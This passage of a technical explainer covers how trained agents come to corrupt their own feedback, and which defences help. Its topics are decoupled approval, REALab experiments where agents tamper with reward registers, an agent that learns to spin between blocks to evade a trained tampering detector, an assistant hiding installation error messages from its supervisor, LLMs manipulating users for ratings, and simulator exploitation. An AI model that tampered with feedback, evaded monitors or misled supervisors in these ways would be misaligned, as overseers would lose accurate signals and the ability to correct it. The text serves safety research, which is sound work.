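and the update favours $m$ over $b$ when $e(m) - e(b) > \delta(b) - \delta(m)$. This is the inequality for simulators again, with approval in place of the path-specific score. Uniform corruption gives every query the same error, so the left side is zero.

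Uesato and colleagues point out that *self-aggrandising* actions, which raise the feedback only for queries about themselves, violate their assumption. Suppose taking such an action $m$ adds $C$ to the approval of $m$ alone. A query about $m$ receives this bonus only when the agent also takes $m$ in that round, which has probability $\pi(m)$, so the average bonus is $C\pi(m)$. With $C = 20$ and a true approval gap of 1, the update favours tampering once the agent takes $m$ more than 5% of the time.

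That 5% is a tipping point. At 4% the bonus is 0.8, so training makes $m$ rarer, which shrinks the bonus further. At 6% the bonus is 1.2, and both the bonus and the probability keep growing. The outcome can therefore depend on how likely $m$ is when training starts. If every other action has an approval of 1, an agent that begins by choosing evenly among 100 actions will tend to unlearn $m$, while one that begins with ten actions will tend to learn it. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a guarantee is possible if self-aggrandising actions are rare enough, but they leave the proof to future work. The threshold depends on $C$, and would be 0.5% if $m$ added 200 points.

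Persuasion usually affects the approval of many replies, so the relevant $\pi(m)$ is their combined probability. This can be substantial even though a chatbot almost never writes exactly the same long reply twice. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) mentions an assistant that persuades its users that the services easiest to automate are also the most important, which raises the approval of every reply that offers those services. A thousand such replies, each with a probability of 0.01%, have a combined probability of 10%.

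An action can also benefit by lowering the approval of its rivals. If $m$ took 20 points from $b$ instead of adding 20 to itself, the sums would be the same. However, if a third action persuades the supervisor to approve of $m$, only $m$ gets the credit. The agent may well learn to do $m$, but this gives it no reason to take the third action.

So far the corruption has lasted for only one answer, but a supervisor, once persuaded, may stay persuaded. Suppose the agent takes $m$ in 1% of steps and can't tell whether it has already persuaded the supervisor. The chance that it has is 4.9% by the fifth step and 5.9% by the sixth. From the sixth step on, the average update favours $m$, even though 1% is well below the threshold. A lasting shift would still cancel if it were the same for all queries.

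Within a single step, the problem would be solved if the supervisor scored each proposed action before the agent carried it out, because the action couldn't affect its own score. Uesato and colleagues describe this scheme but call it impractical. One drawback is that the agent would have to wait for a person at every step. In a post announcing the work, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues say decoupled approval is closely related to counterfactual oracles, which are question-answering systems that never train on an answer a supervisor has read.

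### When the query and the action coincide

The agent can also gain from uniform corruption if it doesn't sample the query independently of its action. Suppose that in a fraction $r$ of rounds, the system asks about the action it took. A designer might want this because people find it easier to judge an action when they can see its results, or a programmer might cause it accidentally by using the same random seed for both samples.

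The agent has then tampered in a share $r + (1-r)\pi(m)$ of the rounds in which it asks about $m$, but only in a share $(1-r)\pi(m)$ of those in which it asks about $b$. The difference is $r$, so $m$ gets an average bonus of $rC$. With $C = 20$ and an approval gap of 1, the bonus outweighs the gap if the query and the action coincide by construction in more than 5% of rounds. Starting with a policy that rarely takes $m$ is no longer safe, because the bonus doesn't depend on how often the agent takes $m$.

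(Coincidences that arise by chance don't matter. Two independent samples from a confident policy will usually be identical, and the proof allows for that.)

Forbidding queries about the action just taken doesn't solve the problem either. With two actions, every query about $b$ would then follow $m$, so $b$ would receive the 20 points. But the same rule would shield an action that annoys the supervisor into marking everything down, because queries about that action would always follow the other one.

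### Why the Q-learning version needs a correction

The second algorithm is based on Q-learning. It estimates the approval of each query, moves that estimate towards each answer it receives, and usually chooses the action or query with the highest estimate. Uesato and colleagues again sample the action and the query separately, but they also divide each update by the current probability of asking that query. Without this *importance-sampling correction*, the agent can learn to tamper even when the corruption is uniform and the two samples are independent in every round.

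The problem arises because the policy changes during training. When the agent favours $m$, it often takes $m$ and often asks about it, so most of its questions about $m$ come from periods when the feedback is badly corrupted. Suppose that tampering adds 10 to every answer, the true approvals are 1 for $b$ and 0 for $m$, and training has two equally long periods.

| | Average answer about $m$ | Average answer about $b$ |
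|---|---|---|
| Period when the agent chooses $m$ 90% of the time | 9 | 10 |
| Period when the agent chooses $m$ 10% of the time | 1 | 2 |
| All answers pooled | 8.2 | 2.8 |
| All answers pooled, with the correction | 5 | 6 |

The good action leads by 1 in both periods, yet the tampering action leads by 5.4 when the answers are pooled, because nine tenths of the questions about it came from the first period. Uesato and colleagues call this confounding, since the policy is a common cause of the action and the query. The correction restores the right order by giving an answer to a question the agent asks 10% of the time nine times the weight of an answer to one it asks 90% of the time. A real Q-learner's running estimate isn't exactly a pooled average, but it has the same imbalance. The policy-gradient version doesn't need a separate correction because the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(k \mid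 s)$ already divides by the probability of the query.

Uesato and colleagues prove that, with the correction and uniform corruption, the differences between the agent's estimates converge to the true differences in approval. They also ran each method 100 times, from random starting estimates, on a problem with the same corruption and approvals as in the table. With the correction, 98% of runs favoured the good action more than 80% of the time, compared with 15% without it and none when the agent asked about the action it had taken. The figure for the policy-gradient version was only 95% because a few starting points were so unfavourable that the agent hardly explored the good action.

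### Apples and register blocks

The main experiment, from 2020, takes place in REALab, a 3D environment that Kumar and colleagues built to study tampering. Feedback reaches the agent only through a physical object called a register, which consists of two blocks and stores a number as the distance between them along one axis. The agent can push, carry or throw the blocks like any other object. Moving one block corrupts the next reading, while moving the other corrupts all later readings too.

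In the Unlock Door task, the agent walks around a large room that contains small apples worth 1 point each. A large apple worth 10 lies behind a door, which the agent opens by standing on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first.

Uesato and colleagues took the approval signal from a neural network that had learned the task from rewards the agent could not corrupt. The network estimated how much an action would help to collect apples, with no added penalty for tampering. They counted an episode as tampering if the register's reading differed from the true feedback by more than 10.0 at any point. They measured each trained agent over 5,000 episodes and averaged the results over two training runs with different random seeds.

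| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled Q-learning, no correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

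The standard agent went straight to the registers, carried them off and ignored the apples. The two approval agents without a separate query considered only one step at a time, so they had no reason to seek out a register, but they tampered with one when they passed it on the way to apples. The agent with secure rewards gained nothing from tampering, so its 6% is presumably the rate of accidental tampering. The decoupled policy gradient matched that rate.

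Most of the improvement over the standard agent came from approval feedback and the short horizon. Decoupling then reduced tampering by another 14 points for Q-learning and 12 for policy gradients. Both drops are well above the variation between seeds, which was under 3 points for these agents, though there were only two seeds. The return barely changed for policy gradients.

In a second task, Seek-Avoid, decoupling made little difference to tampering because the approver had itself learned to avoid it. All the approval agents tampered in only 1–3% of episodes, compared with 68% for the standard agent. When Uesato and colleagues used an approver that was indifferent to tampering, it tampered often, and so did the agents that learned from it. Decoupling prevents an agent from gaining by corrupting the answers, but if the uncorrupted answers favour actions that disturb the registers, the agent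 will still learn those actions.

The detector in the table was a neural network trained on labelled examples of tampering. It penalised the agent in proportion to the estimated probability of tampering and ended the episode if that probability passed 0.5. Uesato and colleagues first tested it on a held-out standard agent, and it caught every episode with tampering. It never stopped the agent with secure rewards, and adding its penalty to that agent's training cut accidental tampering from 6% to 2%.

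They then trained a new agent against the detector. The agent learned to spin between the two blocks and move each a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector. The held-out check had measured how well the detector recognised an agent that hadn't been trained to evade it.

REALab is an easier test of decoupled approval than a real supervisor would be. Uesato and colleagues don't think their assumption of uniform corruption strictly holds there, so the results go somewhat beyond the theorem. But as Kumar and colleagues explain, the registers don't let an agent permanently raise the feedback for particular actions only, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when an agent permanently persuades its supervisor to favor certain actions. An agent can also collect all the apples without touching a register, and in some experiments Kumar and colleagues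 had to move the registers closer before agents discovered tampering. A personal assistant has to talk to its supervisor to do its job, so it has many more chances to discover a way to influence them.

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published replication of these results or published use of decoupled approval to train a language model. Some later methods do train language models on approval one step at a time, but without the separate query. The nearest recent work, *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026), asks a language model to diagnose corruption instead of learning despite it. The model receives one verified record and has to judge from it whether its reward channel is corrupt. As far as its authors know, nobody had tried this before.

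### Judging an action nobody took

Under decoupled approval, the supervisor takes over the simulator's job of imagining the results of an action the agent didn't take. Uesato and colleagues note that this may make approval harder to give. In their experiments, the approver was a network that had already mastered the task. A person who judges a chatbot's advice knows far less about what that advice will lead to. Decoupling also doesn't correct mistakes in $\delta$ itself.

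A supervisor who fails to notice manipulation can be safer than one who accurately forecasts its results. In the invented feed example, a supervisor who overlooks the change in opinions will forecast 3 clicks for the provocative feed and prefer the plain one, which gets 4. A supervisor who has seen many provocative feeds do well, without knowing why, will correctly forecast 8. The second supervisor forecasts better but restores the incentive to influence opinions, because their approval would fall from 8 to 3 if the feed left opinions alone.

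A supervisor who overlooks manipulation can't penalise it, so the agent may still show a manipulative feed that the supervisor approves of for other reasons.

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study a supervisor who sees only part of what happened. In their main example, an assistant installs software and can hide the error messages. If the supervisor sees no errors, the assistant may have left the system untouched or may have hidden a failed installation. If the supervisor assumes the best, training rewards the hiding. They define *overestimation error* as the amount by which the supervisor's estimate of the return exceeds the true return. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that a policy that looks optimal to the supervisor but isn't must increase this error, sacrifice some true return to make a good impression, or both.

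With decoupling, this supervisor would now judge a proposed command before it had produced any output. They can object if they know that the last few characters of the command discard all error messages. Otherwise they will expect a clean screen and approve, much as they would have after seeing one.

False beliefs that the supervisor already holds are also a problem. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a supervisor whose inaccurate news sources lead them to approve of things they would reject if they knew better. A reward based on the supervisor's bank balance wouldn't have this problem, because the balance doesn't depend on what they believe. Approval avoids the wait for results, but it depends on the supervisor's beliefs about the world, and an assistant that answers their questions helps form those beliefs.

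The same applies when ordinary users act as the supervisors. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, argue that training a language model to maximise its users' feedback encourages it to manipulate or deceive vulnerable users. Under decoupled approval, a chatbot might send a customer one reply and ask for approval of another. If the first reply flatters the customer, it may improve their mood and lead them to rate any second reply more highly. That corruption is roughly uniform, so decoupling would remove most of the benefit. But if the first reply falsely claims that a certain television has 8K resolution, the customer will rate replies that recommend it more highly and other replies lower. The false claim is self-aggrandising, and decoupling leaves it with a bonus that grows as the chatbot makes the claim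 more often. The hindsight ratings of Liang and colleagues address this lie more directly, but they reintroduce a simulated outcome and its errors.

Uesato and colleagues mention proposals for making the supervisor's job easier, such as letting the trained agent help assess a query. This would be valuable where the supervisor can't foresee the consequences alone. But if the agent's explanation of a query makes the proposed action sound better than it is, it raises approval every time the supervisor is asked about that action, whatever action the agent took. Sampling the query independently of the action taken doesn't protect against this.

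## How optimisation finds the simulator's errors

An agent that tries many explanations and keeps those that win approval will drift towards misleading ones, even if it had no tendency to mislead at the start. The same thing can happen with a simulator. The examples so far mostly involved a single influencing action that an error might happen to favour. But a trained agent compares many plans and picks the one with the highest computed score, which is likely to be a plan whose value the simulator overestimates. Researchers call this *model exploitation*.

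Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, set out the usual procedure for learning with a model:

1. The agent acts in the real world and records what happens.
2. The designers fit a model to the records, so that it predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action.
3. They search for the policy that earns the most reward inside the model.
4. The agent acts on the new policy, adds to the records, and the cycle repeats.

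The model is most accurate in situations the old policy often visited, but step 3 doesn't restrict the search to those situations. The agent passes over plans that the model underrates, so those mistakes have little effect, but it adopts plans that the model overrates.

### Fireballs that never come

In the best-known case, Ha and Schmidhuber (*World Models*, 2018) trained an agent to play a version of the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs across a room. The agent's score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100. They first trained a neural network on 10,000 runs of random play to predict the game, then trained a small controller entirely inside the network's predictions.

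In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that, in some runs, kept the simulated monsters from ever firing. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller moved in a way that made the fireball vanish, but neither tactic worked in the real game.

Ha and Schmidhuber then varied a "temperature" setting that controls how random the model's predictions are.

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
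|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A random policy scores 210 in the real game. At the temperature in the first row, the simulated monsters never fire whatever the agent does, so almost any policy gets a near-perfect score. This is mostly not exploitation, though it looks like the most extreme case, because the error is about the same for every action and so gives the agent nothing to learn from. The agent does exploit the vanishing fireballs, because that error rewards particular movements.

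The controller could also read the network's internal state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. This access made it easier to find movements that manipulated the simulation.

### The best of a thousand plans

A simulator can be right on average and still mislead an agent that searches enough plans. Suppose the simulator correctly gives a harmless action a score of 1. Another $n$ plans influence the protected variable. Each has a true path-specific score of 0, but the simulator adds an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.4.

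| Influencing plans considered | Average score of the best one | Chance that at least one beats the harmless action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 0.62 | 6% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 46% |
| 1,000 | 1.30 | 99.8% |
| 10,000 | 1.54 | nearly 100% |

An agent that considers ten influencing plans usually makes the right choice, while one that considers a thousand almost never does. The simulator is equally accurate in both cases. Designers who checked it on a random sample of plans would find no bias and a typical error well below the margin of 1.

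With these numbers, about 112 influencing plans give an even chance that at least one will beat the harmless action. Halving the standard deviation to 0.2 raises that number to about 2.4 million. Accuracy helps this much only because the errors are assumed to be normally distributed, which makes large ones extremely rare. Suppose instead that the simulator is exactly right about 99% of influencing plans and overrates the other 1% by 4 points. The standard deviation is still about 0.4, but 69 plans are enough for an even chance. Halving the errors to 2 points makes no difference, because a plan overrated by 2 points still beats the harmless action.

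The simulator's errors also won't be fully independent. It will make mostly the same errors on a thousand slight variations of one post, so those variations give the agent far fewer than a thousand separate chances to find an error it can exploit.

Modern planners consider many plans. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) describes the standard planner of the agent TD-MPC2, which refines 512 candidate plans over six rounds before every action. With plans three steps long, that takes 9,216 evaluations of the model. Spieler and Behnke's own method needs only 15, because it calculates which small changes to a plan would raise its predicted score and makes them. Using fewer evaluations doesn't necessarily make the search weaker, since raising the predicted score can lead to an overrated plan as easily as to a good one. Spieler and Behnke note that planning may query the model about states and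 actions it has never seen, and they subtract a penalty where the model's value estimates disagree.

### What a small one-step error guarantees

If a simulator's prediction for the next step is almost right, one might hope that its long-run scores are almost right too. The *simulation lemma*, introduced by Kearns and Singh in work on exploration, bounds how far they can be off. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, so that a reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as one now. If the model's rewards are correct and it misplaces at most a share $\delta$ of the probability of the next state, its error on the value of any policy is at most

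$$\frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, improve this to

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}$$

and prove that no smaller bound holds in general. (They measure the error by adding up the absolute differences in probability, which gives 0.02 where $\delta$ is 1%. They also allow for errors in the rewards.)

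The following table shows both bounds for a one-step error of 1%.

| Discount factor | Highest possible value | Original bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

At a discount of 0.99, the original lemma allows an error of 99 on a scale from 0 to 100, so it guarantees almost nothing. The original proof in effect adds a further 1% of all the probability to the model's error at every step, and the total eventually exceeds 100%. Lobel and Parr instead track how much of the probability the model and the world still share. At least 99% of the shared part remains shared after each step, so after 69 steps they still share at least about half.

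Even under the tight bound, the estimate of a single policy's value can be off by almost 50 points out of 100. But designers want to know how much worse the policy trained in the model is than the best policy in the real world, and the bound on that gap is twice as large, at 99.5 points. Guaranteeing a single policy's value to within 1 point would require a one-step error of about 0.01%.

These are worst cases, and a typical model with a 1% error may do much better. But the lemma is optimistic in assuming that the error is at most 1% in every state. Designers usually measure the error on records produced by an earlier policy, and the new policy may visit other states. Janner and colleagues derive a bound that also grows with the difference between the two policies and, taken literally, implies that the agent should never use the model.

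They then measured the model's error in practice. It increased as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data, but more slowly when there was more data. They got good results by simulating only a few steps at a time, starting from real recorded states. When they combined several models, this was enough to prevent exploitation on their simulated robot-control tasks. Ordinary prediction errors therefore don't always ruin a policy, even when optimisation favours policies that exploit them.

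### Accurate models that reverse a ranking

Since the agent's choice depends only on how the simulator ranks its options, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation by rankings. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the value of policy $\pi$ when the world follows the transition model $T$, which gives the probability of each next state. Two transition models $T$ and $T'$ are *exploitable* for a given task and set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

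$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi).$$

One of the two models can be the real world and the other the simulator. The definition then requires only that they rank two policies differently.

The main theorem shows that such a pair almost always exists. It assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, and that the set of policies includes at least one policy that gives every action a positive probability, along with all sufficiently small changes to that policy. Under these conditions, any two models are exploitable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The result still holds if the set contains only nearly optimal policies, or only policies that almost always choose the same action in a given state.

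A small example shows why the theorem is so sweeping. Suppose three feeds would really get 10, 6 and 0 clicks, and the simulator predicts 10, 5 and 0. The simulator ranks the feeds correctly, but an agent can also mix them. Showing the first feed 55% of the time and the third 45% averages 5.5 clicks, both in reality and in the simulator. The simulator therefore ranks this mixture above the second feed, even though the second feed would really get more clicks.

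The proof generalises this. With finitely many states, a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, so it changes smoothly as the policy changes. Suppose a small adjustment to some policy raises its value in one model and lowers it in the other. That adjustment and its opposite then give two policies that the models rank in opposite orders. To avoid this, the two values must increase in the same direction at every policy in the set. Because the values are ratios of polynomials, agreement in even a small region extends to all policies, so the two models must rank all policies identically.

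The theorem is less alarming than the paper's title, because it doesn't show that the reversal is large or that it affects the agent's final policy. In the example, the first feed is still best in both the simulator and the real world, so an agent that searched thoroughly would choose it.

The paper's discussion of finite sets of policies is also weaker evidence of danger than it first appears. An earlier theorem guarantees that, apart from some degenerate cases, every such set has an imperfect reward function that never reverses a ranking. The paper uses a counterexample to show that the corresponding guarantee fails for transition models. But every possible transition model in that counterexample ranks the three policies in the same order, so nothing is exploitable.

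To separate small reversals from large ones, the paper calls two models *$\varepsilon$-exploitable* if they disagree about two policies and each model puts its preferred policy ahead by more than $\varepsilon$. It then derives a *safe horizon*, a planning length up to which such a disagreement can't occur. With $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$, roughly the number of steps the agent plans ahead, the condition is

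$$\frac{\delta h(h-1)}{1+\delta(h-1)} \le \varepsilon,$$

and the safe horizon is the largest $h$ that meets it. For $\delta = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, that is 11 steps.

The proof is by contradiction. If both gaps exceeded $\varepsilon$, adding them would show that the two models' errors on the two policies total more than $2\varepsilon$. The tight simulation lemma bounds each error by the left side of the condition, so that side would have to exceed $\varepsilon$, which the condition rules out.

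The example that proves the bound tight also shows how an accurate model can rank two actions in the wrong order. An agent earns 1 point per step as long as it stays in a certain state. One action always keeps it there, while the other has a 1% chance at each step of ending the rewards for good. The simulator swaps the effects of the two actions, so its next-step probabilities are off by at most 1 percentage point. With a discount factor of 0.99, always taking the safe action is worth 100 points and always taking the risky one is worth 50.25, but the simulator gives the opposite values.

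Typical gaps may be much smaller than the bounds. The paper compares the two in some three-state examples, where the highest possible value is 10. One pair of models with $\delta = 0.81$ had a gap of 0.66 and a bound of 8.79, while another with $\delta = 0.64$ had a gap of 4.35 and a bound of 8.52. The less accurate model had the smaller gap, so one-step accuracy is a poor guide to how exploitable a model is in individual cases.

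All this also applies to path-specific objectives, because designers who cut the arrows into the protected variable are left with an ordinary decision problem. A learned version of that problem will almost certainly misrank some pair of policies, though the two policies might differ only in their thumbnails.

### Inputs that mislead the model

Some researchers deliberately look for inputs that mislead world models. In *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026) study an attacker who can read a model's weights and make small changes to the images it receives, but can't change the real situation. In the models they consider, an encoder turns an image into a latent state, and a predictor predicts how that state will change after each action.

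In a *state hallucination* attack, the altered image produces the latent state of a different situation, so the model predicts the future from the wrong starting point. In a *dynamic shift* attack, the model treats one action as another, such as "stop" as "speed up". State hallucination can mislead a planner choosing its next action, but it has less effect on a policy trained across all states because it doesn't change which action is best in each state. A dynamic shift attack can change what such a policy learns.

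Rathbun and colleagues distinguish accuracy on unaltered images from *robustness*, which means superficial changes to an image don't change the model's predictions. A model can have either one without the other. They also prove that if the encoder gives two situations the same latent state, and some action has different results in them, every predictor will be wrong about that action's result in at least one of the situations.

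An agent in training differs from an outside attacker in that it normally can't edit the simulator's input directly and is searching for a high score rather than a particular mistake. But if the simulator reads posts that the agent writes, the agent's search may still find the kind of input an attacker would use, and it isn't limited to tiny changes in pixels. Suppose the designers give the simulator a user's original opinions along with a proposed post, and some phrase in the post makes the encoder produce the latent state of a user who has already changed their mind. All later predictions will then be about the changed user, even though the opinions the designers supplied were correct.

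If a phrase misleads the encoder but has no effect on real users, the agent will fill its posts with useless text. The error restores an incentive to influence people only if whatever misleads the encoder also tends to influence real users.

Such errors can be hard to notice because developers use the same model for several purposes. Rathbun and colleagues point out that one compromised world model can cause errors in planning, training and evaluation at once. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on world models, explains that in Dreamer-type agents the policy, value estimates and simulated futures all depend on the same encoded state, so a misleading image affects all of them. An agent that exploits such an error in training would therefore also score well in a test that uses the same simulator.

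Rathbun and colleagues report that training encoders on altered images significantly improved robustness in all four families of world model they tested.

### Do the errors favour influence?

Exploiting the simulator's errors restores the incentive the designers meant to remove only if those errors favour plans that influence the protected variable. There is some reason to expect this even if the simulator has no bias towards such plans. When a plan changes a user's opinions, the simulation puts the original opinions back but keeps the plan's other effects, and the data seldom or never contain that combination. The data probably do contain cases similar to a plan that leaves opinions alone, because the simulation then matches what would happen in the real world. The simulator is therefore likely to make larger errors about plans that influence opinions, both overestimates and underestimates.

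A small difference in the spread of the simulator's errors is enough to make an optimiser favour influencing plans. Suppose it compares 1,000 influencing plans with 1,000 others, all with a true score of 0 and independent normal errors. If the errors have the same standard deviation in both groups, the plan with the highest score is an influencing one half the time. If the standard deviation is 0.25 for influencing plans and 0.2 for the others, this rises to about 93% of the time.

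The winning plan usually meets the test for a restored incentive, because its influence raises its score. If the plan left the user's opinions alone, the simulator would be scoring a familiar combination, so the unusually large overestimate would probably disappear and the score would fall. Influence does not raise the score on average across all 1,000 plans, but the search selects plans for which it does.

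The errors may also be biased. Designers protect a variable because influencing it raises reward in the real world, so plans that influence it earn high rewards in the data. A simulator that fails to separate a plan from its usual consequences will tend to predict those high rewards, as it did with the mace and the longsword. In the earlier example with a margin of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.4, an average overestimate of 0.4 reduces the number of plans needed for even odds from 112 to about 10.

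Exploitation is also harder to correct here than in the Doom game. If Ha and Schmidhuber's agent had gone back to the real game, it would have met real fireballs, and a model trained on the new records could have learned that dodging in a certain way doesn't stop them. Steps 1 and 4 of the usual procedure are meant to allow this correction. With an imputed value, however, the overrated outcome is never observed. Suppose the simulator predicts that an unchanged user would click 4.5 times on a provocative feed, when the right answer is 3. If real users change their opinions and click 8 times, the new record doesn't contradict the prediction and, if anything, makes the feed look like a success.

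For the same reason, the short simulations that worked for Janner and colleagues may help less here. They start from states the agent has visited, but the states that cause trouble are ones the designers have edited. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) proposes estimating the region in which a model is accurate enough for the benefits of a long simulation to outweigh the risk of exploitation. A simulation of an influencing plan can leave this region as soon as it restores the original opinions, however short it is.

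There are also good reasons to doubt that exploitation will usually take this form. Unfamiliar combinations can make a simulator too pessimistic, in which case the agent avoids influence more than it needs to. Most available plans may not influence the protected variable at all. If only 10 in 1,000 do, and errors are distributed the same way across all the plans, an influencing plan will score highest just 1% of the time. Influence can also be slow or take a lot of resources, and a recommender that chooses among a few dozen posts one step at a time does little searching.

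If the reward is the sum of one part that depends on the protected variable and another that depends on everything else, the simulator can learn each part from ordinary data and never has to evaluate an unfamiliar combination.

The experiments described earlier give the doubters some support. The recommender trained by Farquhar and colleagues showed no sign of exploiting its crude baselines, and Liang and colleagues' chatbots did almost as well with a weaker world model. But neither experiment tested a powerful search against a learned simulator that had to predict combinations missing from the data. The argument for a restored incentive is strongest in that case, and more capable agents will make it more common because they can find more ways to influence people and compare more plans.

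### Gaming a reward function or changing it

Current-reward-function optimisation requires less of the simulator, but its search still has many chances to find the simulator's errors. The agent in Everitt and colleagues' pseudo-code predicts the states each possible policy would lead to, adds up the rewards that the current reward function gives those states, and follows the policy with the highest total.

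The designers may have learned both the transition model and the reward function from data. If the transition model contributes errors with a standard deviation of 0.4 and the reward function contributes independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.3, the total error has a standard deviation of 0.5. In the example with a margin of 1, this lowers the number of plans needed for even odds from 112 to 31.

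Most plans chosen this way would *game* the reward function and not change it. Everitt and colleagues draw this distinction carefully. An agent that games a reward function finds states to which it wrongly gives a high reward. An agent that tampers with the reward function alters the function itself or the feedback that trains it. Here are four invented or adapted faults in the gridworld with rocks and diamonds, where the current reward function is supposed to give 1 point for each diamond in the goal area:

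| Fault | What the agent does | Does it gain by changing the reward function? |
|---|---|---|
| The learned reward function counts shiny rocks as diamonds | Collects shiny rocks | No |
| The transition model predicts that a diamond pushed against a wall becomes two | Pushes diamonds against walls | No |
| The transition model predicts more diamonds when the rock parameter is +1 | Steps on the tile that changes the parameter | Yes |
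| The reward function judges camera images, and the agent can put fake diamonds on the lens | Covers the lens with fake diamonds | No, but it corrupts the function's input |

The third fault could easily come from the training data. Suppose the earlier runs with the rock parameter at +1 happened to use better-trained agents, which also delivered more diamonds. The transition model might then predict 2 diamonds normally and 2.4 with the parameter at +1. If the detour to the tile lowers the score by 0.1, the plan that changes the parameter scores highest, at 2.3. If stepping on the tile left the parameter unchanged, the plan would score 1.9, so the restored incentive is 0.4.

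The reward function is assumed to be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This is true of the real gridworld but false in the simulator, which the agent uses to plan. A network trained on pictures of the gridworld could infer the reward parameters from the tiles if the pictures show them. This could happen even though the pseudo-code for the agent that ignores future changes gives the transition model only the current state and a policy, not the reward parameters.

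The camera example works even if the transition model is accurate. In Everitt and colleagues' version, the agent sees only four nearby tiles and can add fake diamonds to its view, as if taping pictures to the lens. The simulator correctly predicts that the camera will then show a goal area full of diamonds, and the current reward function rewards that image. They call this *RF-input tampering* and treat it as a special kind of gaming.

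One proposal is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of on its latest image. Since the agent can later remove the fake pictures and see the real tiles again, keeping track of where the diamonds really are helps a model trained to predict future images. But the reward function then has to interpret those beliefs correctly, or the agent may be able to game it by getting into a belief state that the function misinterprets.

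Users can correct gaming more easily than tampering. An agent that collects shiny rocks and ignores future changes to its reward function has no reason to stop the user from fixing that function. But someone has to notice the problem first, and protecting the reward function doesn't make it more accurate. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't solve the problem of specifying a good reward function.

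Designers who see an agent prefer the worse of two policies also can't tell from that preference alone that the transition model is to blame. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that whenever a wrong transition model reverses the ranking of two policies, some wrong reward function would reverse the same ranking even with perfect transitions. The converse is false, because some mistakes in a reward function have no equivalent in any transition model.

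## Testing for a restored incentive and correcting the simulator

The protected variable can change once people use a trained agent even if the agent has no incentive to influence it, so observing a change is not enough to show that the incentive has been restored. In the recommender simulation of Farquhar and colleagues, even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift in users' preferences.

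Suppose, with invented numbers, that preferences drift by 0.10 under random recommendations, 0.25 under path-specific training and 0.30 under ordinary training. Exposure alone would explain the first 0.10. The next 0.15 would come from accuracy, since an accurate recommender keeps showing people the same topics. The incentive would explain only the last 0.05, although someone who measured only the ordinary recommender would see a drift of 0.30.

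This subtraction works only if the two trained recommenders are about equally accurate. In the real experiment they were, so the smaller drift under path-specific training is fair evidence that the incentive had been adding to the drift. Context swapping doesn't allow the same comparison, because it also changed the recommenders' accuracy. Computing the path-specific scores added less than 15% to the training time.

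Stable user preferences don't prove that an incentive is absent either. A restored incentive can be too weak to change the agent's choice, as with the 0.5% leak in the barging example. An agent that foresees changes to its objective may also deliberately keep a user's preferences stable.

### Four tests

Designers can learn more by testing how the simulator computes the score. The table applies four tests to faults from the earlier examples. The last fault, an ordinary overestimate, doesn't restore an incentive.

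| Fault | Imputed value changes with the action? | Score falls without the influence? | Second simulator disagrees? | Randomised trial contradicts the simulator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated person sometimes moves when pushed | Yes | Yes | If it doesn't share the leak | No |
| Simulation refreshes the user's opinions halfway | Yes, after the refresh | Yes | Not if it refreshes too | No |
| Simulator predicts an open path from the splash | No | Yes | If it relies on another cue | Only if some splashes happen without a fall |
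| Simulator predicts clicks from slang | No | No | If it credits opinions instead | Only if some users learn the slang alone |
| Simulator overrates bright thumbnails | No | No | If it doesn't share the error | Yes |

The imputed value must not depend on anything downstream of the action. To trace it, designers start the simulator twice from the same situation with the same random numbers, change only the agent's action, and compare the imputed values at every later step. Reading the code may be enough if a program overwrites the protected variable with a fixed value, but a learned simulator needs repeated runs. In the barging example with a penalty of 0.1 for the extra step, pushing becomes worthwhile once the leak exceeds about 1.1%, and about 270 simulated pushes without a leak would rule out one that large with 95% confidence. If pushing carries no penalty, any leak makes it worthwhile,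 so no number of clean runs can rule out the incentive.

The test should use the trained agent's own attempts at influence, because training may have found the one kind that affects the simulator's imputed value. Designers who refit the simulator on new data also have to track the effect of actions across refits, since an action in one round can change the value imputed in the next.

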